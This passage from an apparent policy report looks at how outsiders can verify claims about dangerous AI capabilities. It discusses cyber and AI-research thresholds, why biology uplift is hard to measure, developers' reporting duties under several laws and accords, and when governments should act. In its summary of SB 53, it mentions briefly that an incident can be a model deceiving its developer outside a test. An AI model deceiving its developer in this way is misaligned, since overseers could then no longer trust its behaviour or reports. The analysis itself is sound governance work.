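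Under this rule, one lucky run can still decide the matter, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to prevent. They require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the exact method they specify, it is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. In ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 1% would trigger the safeguards about 10% of the time, and a model with a rate of 10% would fail to trigger them about 35% of the time. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would take three successes in ten runs. Anterola and colleagues also suggest higher steps, for finding flaws without help and for attacking hardened targets, which matter more now that the best models have solved harder ranges.

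For AI that does AI research, their threshold is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months, with no estimate of harm. Outsiders could check this from benchmark scores, but only afterwards, so this check would always date the capability at least three months late. The scores alone also wouldn't show which model had caused the acceleration.

### Why biology has no number yet

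The formula doesn't work for biology because nobody can observe any of its three inputs. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has measured the chance of completing every stage of an attack, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Researchers can correct an estimate about cyberattacks against records of real break-ins, but in biology they have to ask experts how an imaginary attacker would fare, and they have no data to check the answers.

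Anterola and colleagues also looked for a biology test that could serve the same purpose as The Last Ones, but found none that was hard enough for current models, validated by more than one organisation, and broad enough to cover the whole process. One widely used set of planning questions is already saturated. The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test is about 52%, so models still have room to improve, but the test covers only one part of the process.

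Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering all of it, but outsiders can't repeat them. In one series, uplift rose from 1.82x with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97x with Opus 4.5, just below the 2x limit Anthropic had set in advance. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

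Experts also disagree about how many routes an attacker has through each stage of an attack. An attacker must complete every stage, so help with a stage that was already likely to succeed barely changes the overall chance of success. That is a reason to discount high scores on planning questions. But if a stage has several possible routes, treating it as a single obstacle makes the attack look harder than it is. Automated laboratories may also be lowering some of the physical obstacles.

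Anterola and colleagues could therefore only describe what a future threshold might look like. Experts would have to estimate, with stated uncertainty, that a model had, for example, doubled the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping with the physical and practical stages that now stop most people. Nobody has yet collected such estimates.

### What developers have to report

As of December 2026, neither the two main US state laws nor the White House accord requires a developer to report a dangerous capability merely because it has found one, though the European code comes closer to doing so.

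| Rule | Must a developer report a new capability? | Who receives reports | How fast | Do they become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only as part of wider risk summaries | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months for internal use; 15 days for a critical safety incident | Risk summaries do at a model's release; the others are confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | No, only safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not automatically; the office issues annual reports |
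| EU code of practice | Yes, if it undermines the case that a released model is safe | The European Commission's AI Office | A reasonable time; 2 to 15 days for serious incidents | Only summaries, where needed |
| White House accord | No | A committee of the company's own board | No deadline | No |

SB 53's incident rules cover events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If people are in immediate danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A model that finds zero-days during a test meets none of these conditions. Anthropic could therefore have kept quiet about Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026 without missing an incident deadline, although a quarterly summary might have mentioned it. California can fine a company for breaking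 its own safety framework, but the law sets no common threshold that every company must meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that what counts as breaking a framework is legally unclear.

Companies that sign the EU code must give the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models around the time of its release in Europe. They must update the report if they have reason to think their argument for the model's safety no longer holds. A newly found capability could easily invalidate that argument, but the company is the first to judge whether it does.

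President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. So the auditor's job is to check whether a company's controls work, not whether its announcements are true. An audit could still help establish when a capability first appeared if it showed that the company's monitoring would detect a new capability promptly.

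The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, long before any auditing is done.

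The accord came with no enforcement mechanism either, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said he expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they can't see inside each other's laboratories.

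The government may learn more through a separate federal scheme. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an order of 2 June lets companies submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. If a company takes part, officials could learn of a capability before the public does, but the company's own staff may already have used the model for months.

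Lawsuits can also reveal information that no disclosure rule covers. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs could demand internal records.

### Acting before the checks are finished

A government has to decide what to do while it waits for the checks. Supporters of acting on unverified claims argue that delay is harmful when models improve every few months. Anthropic's partners started fixing flaws in April 2026 based on an announcement that outsiders could hardly check. If they had waited for Epoch AI's analysis in June, attackers would have had two more months to find the same flaws. A government that insists on complete proof may never get it for current models, since the laboratory trial of novices tested models that were already out of date when its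 results appeared.

Those who want verification first answer that attention and trust are limited. Most of the reports from Anthropic's programme that curl's maintainers assessed did not describe vulnerabilities, but each one took someone's time. Early measures can also outlast the alarm that prompted them, even if they don't work. Some officials worry about competitiveness. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had postponed a White House ceremony less than two weeks before signing the June order because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Since companies can gain from alarming announcements, a government that always reacts to them may encourage more.

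Much of this disagreement is about large responses, and a government can start with a small one. Suppose a claim takes a month to check and, if it is true, 100 units of harm will occur during that month. Halting a release would prevent all of that harm but cause 40 units of its own. Warning software maintainers and limiting access to the model for a month would prevent half of the harm and cause 4 units.

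| Chance the claim is true | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of the small response | Expected cost of the full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.5 | 40 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 | 40 |
| 80% | 80 | 44 | 40 |

In this example, the small response is best when the claim has an 8% to 72% chance of being true. The numbers are invented, but the range will be wide whenever a cheap measure prevents much of the harm.

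False alarms can still weaken the case for a small response. If earlier ones have made people take warnings less seriously, so that the response now prevents only a quarter of the harm, its expected loss at a 20% chance rises from 14 to 19, which is hardly better than waiting. A government can limit the damage by stating how strong its evidence is and by warning only the people who can act on the problem. It can also set each measure to lapse on a fixed date unless better evidence arrives.

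If a company announces a capability without supporting evidence, a government might ask it to preserve its logs and give testers access. If independent testers reproduce the result, the government might warn defenders and ask for tighter limits on who can use the model. It would usually wait for a second team to confirm the result before taking more disruptive measures, such as blocking a release, unless the harm was likely to come first. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, tightening security before it had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level.

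This approach needs an exception for irreversible steps. A company that holds back a model for a month can release it later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A fairly weak suspicion can therefore justify delaying the release of weights, even if it wouldn't justify restricting a model that the company can withdraw.

### Testers, access and secrecy

Few people are qualified to do these checks. Even AISI needed two other organisations to help it build and review a single test, the Zero Energy range. Many developers also haven't committed to much internal checking. In SaferAI's review of 12 safety frameworks, seven companies scored zero for the role of internal audit. Six companies are hiring outside auditors at the same time, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

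Testers also depend on the companies for access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but the European Commission did not confirm an agreement to use the model until 1 June, according to PPC Land. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models. Such agreements are valuable, but testers may hesitate to embarrass a company if they need its goodwill to test its next model. Legal rights of access would help, as would secure facilities where outsiders could test a model without putting its weights at risk.

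Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of an unpatched flaw, could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Testers can still publish the date, the model version, the number of runs, the budget, the control model's result and the verdict. Those facts are enough to date a capability and give an attacker very little help.

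Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend. The framework for the federal reviews that began with the June order was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish it. Without it, outsiders can't tell what a review covers or how far to trust a favourable one. Official reassurances are hard to judge for the same reason. In December, The Jerusalem Post reported that the task force and the companies had repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This claim about what AI can do may well be right, but independent cryptographers can check it only if they can see the reasoning behind it.
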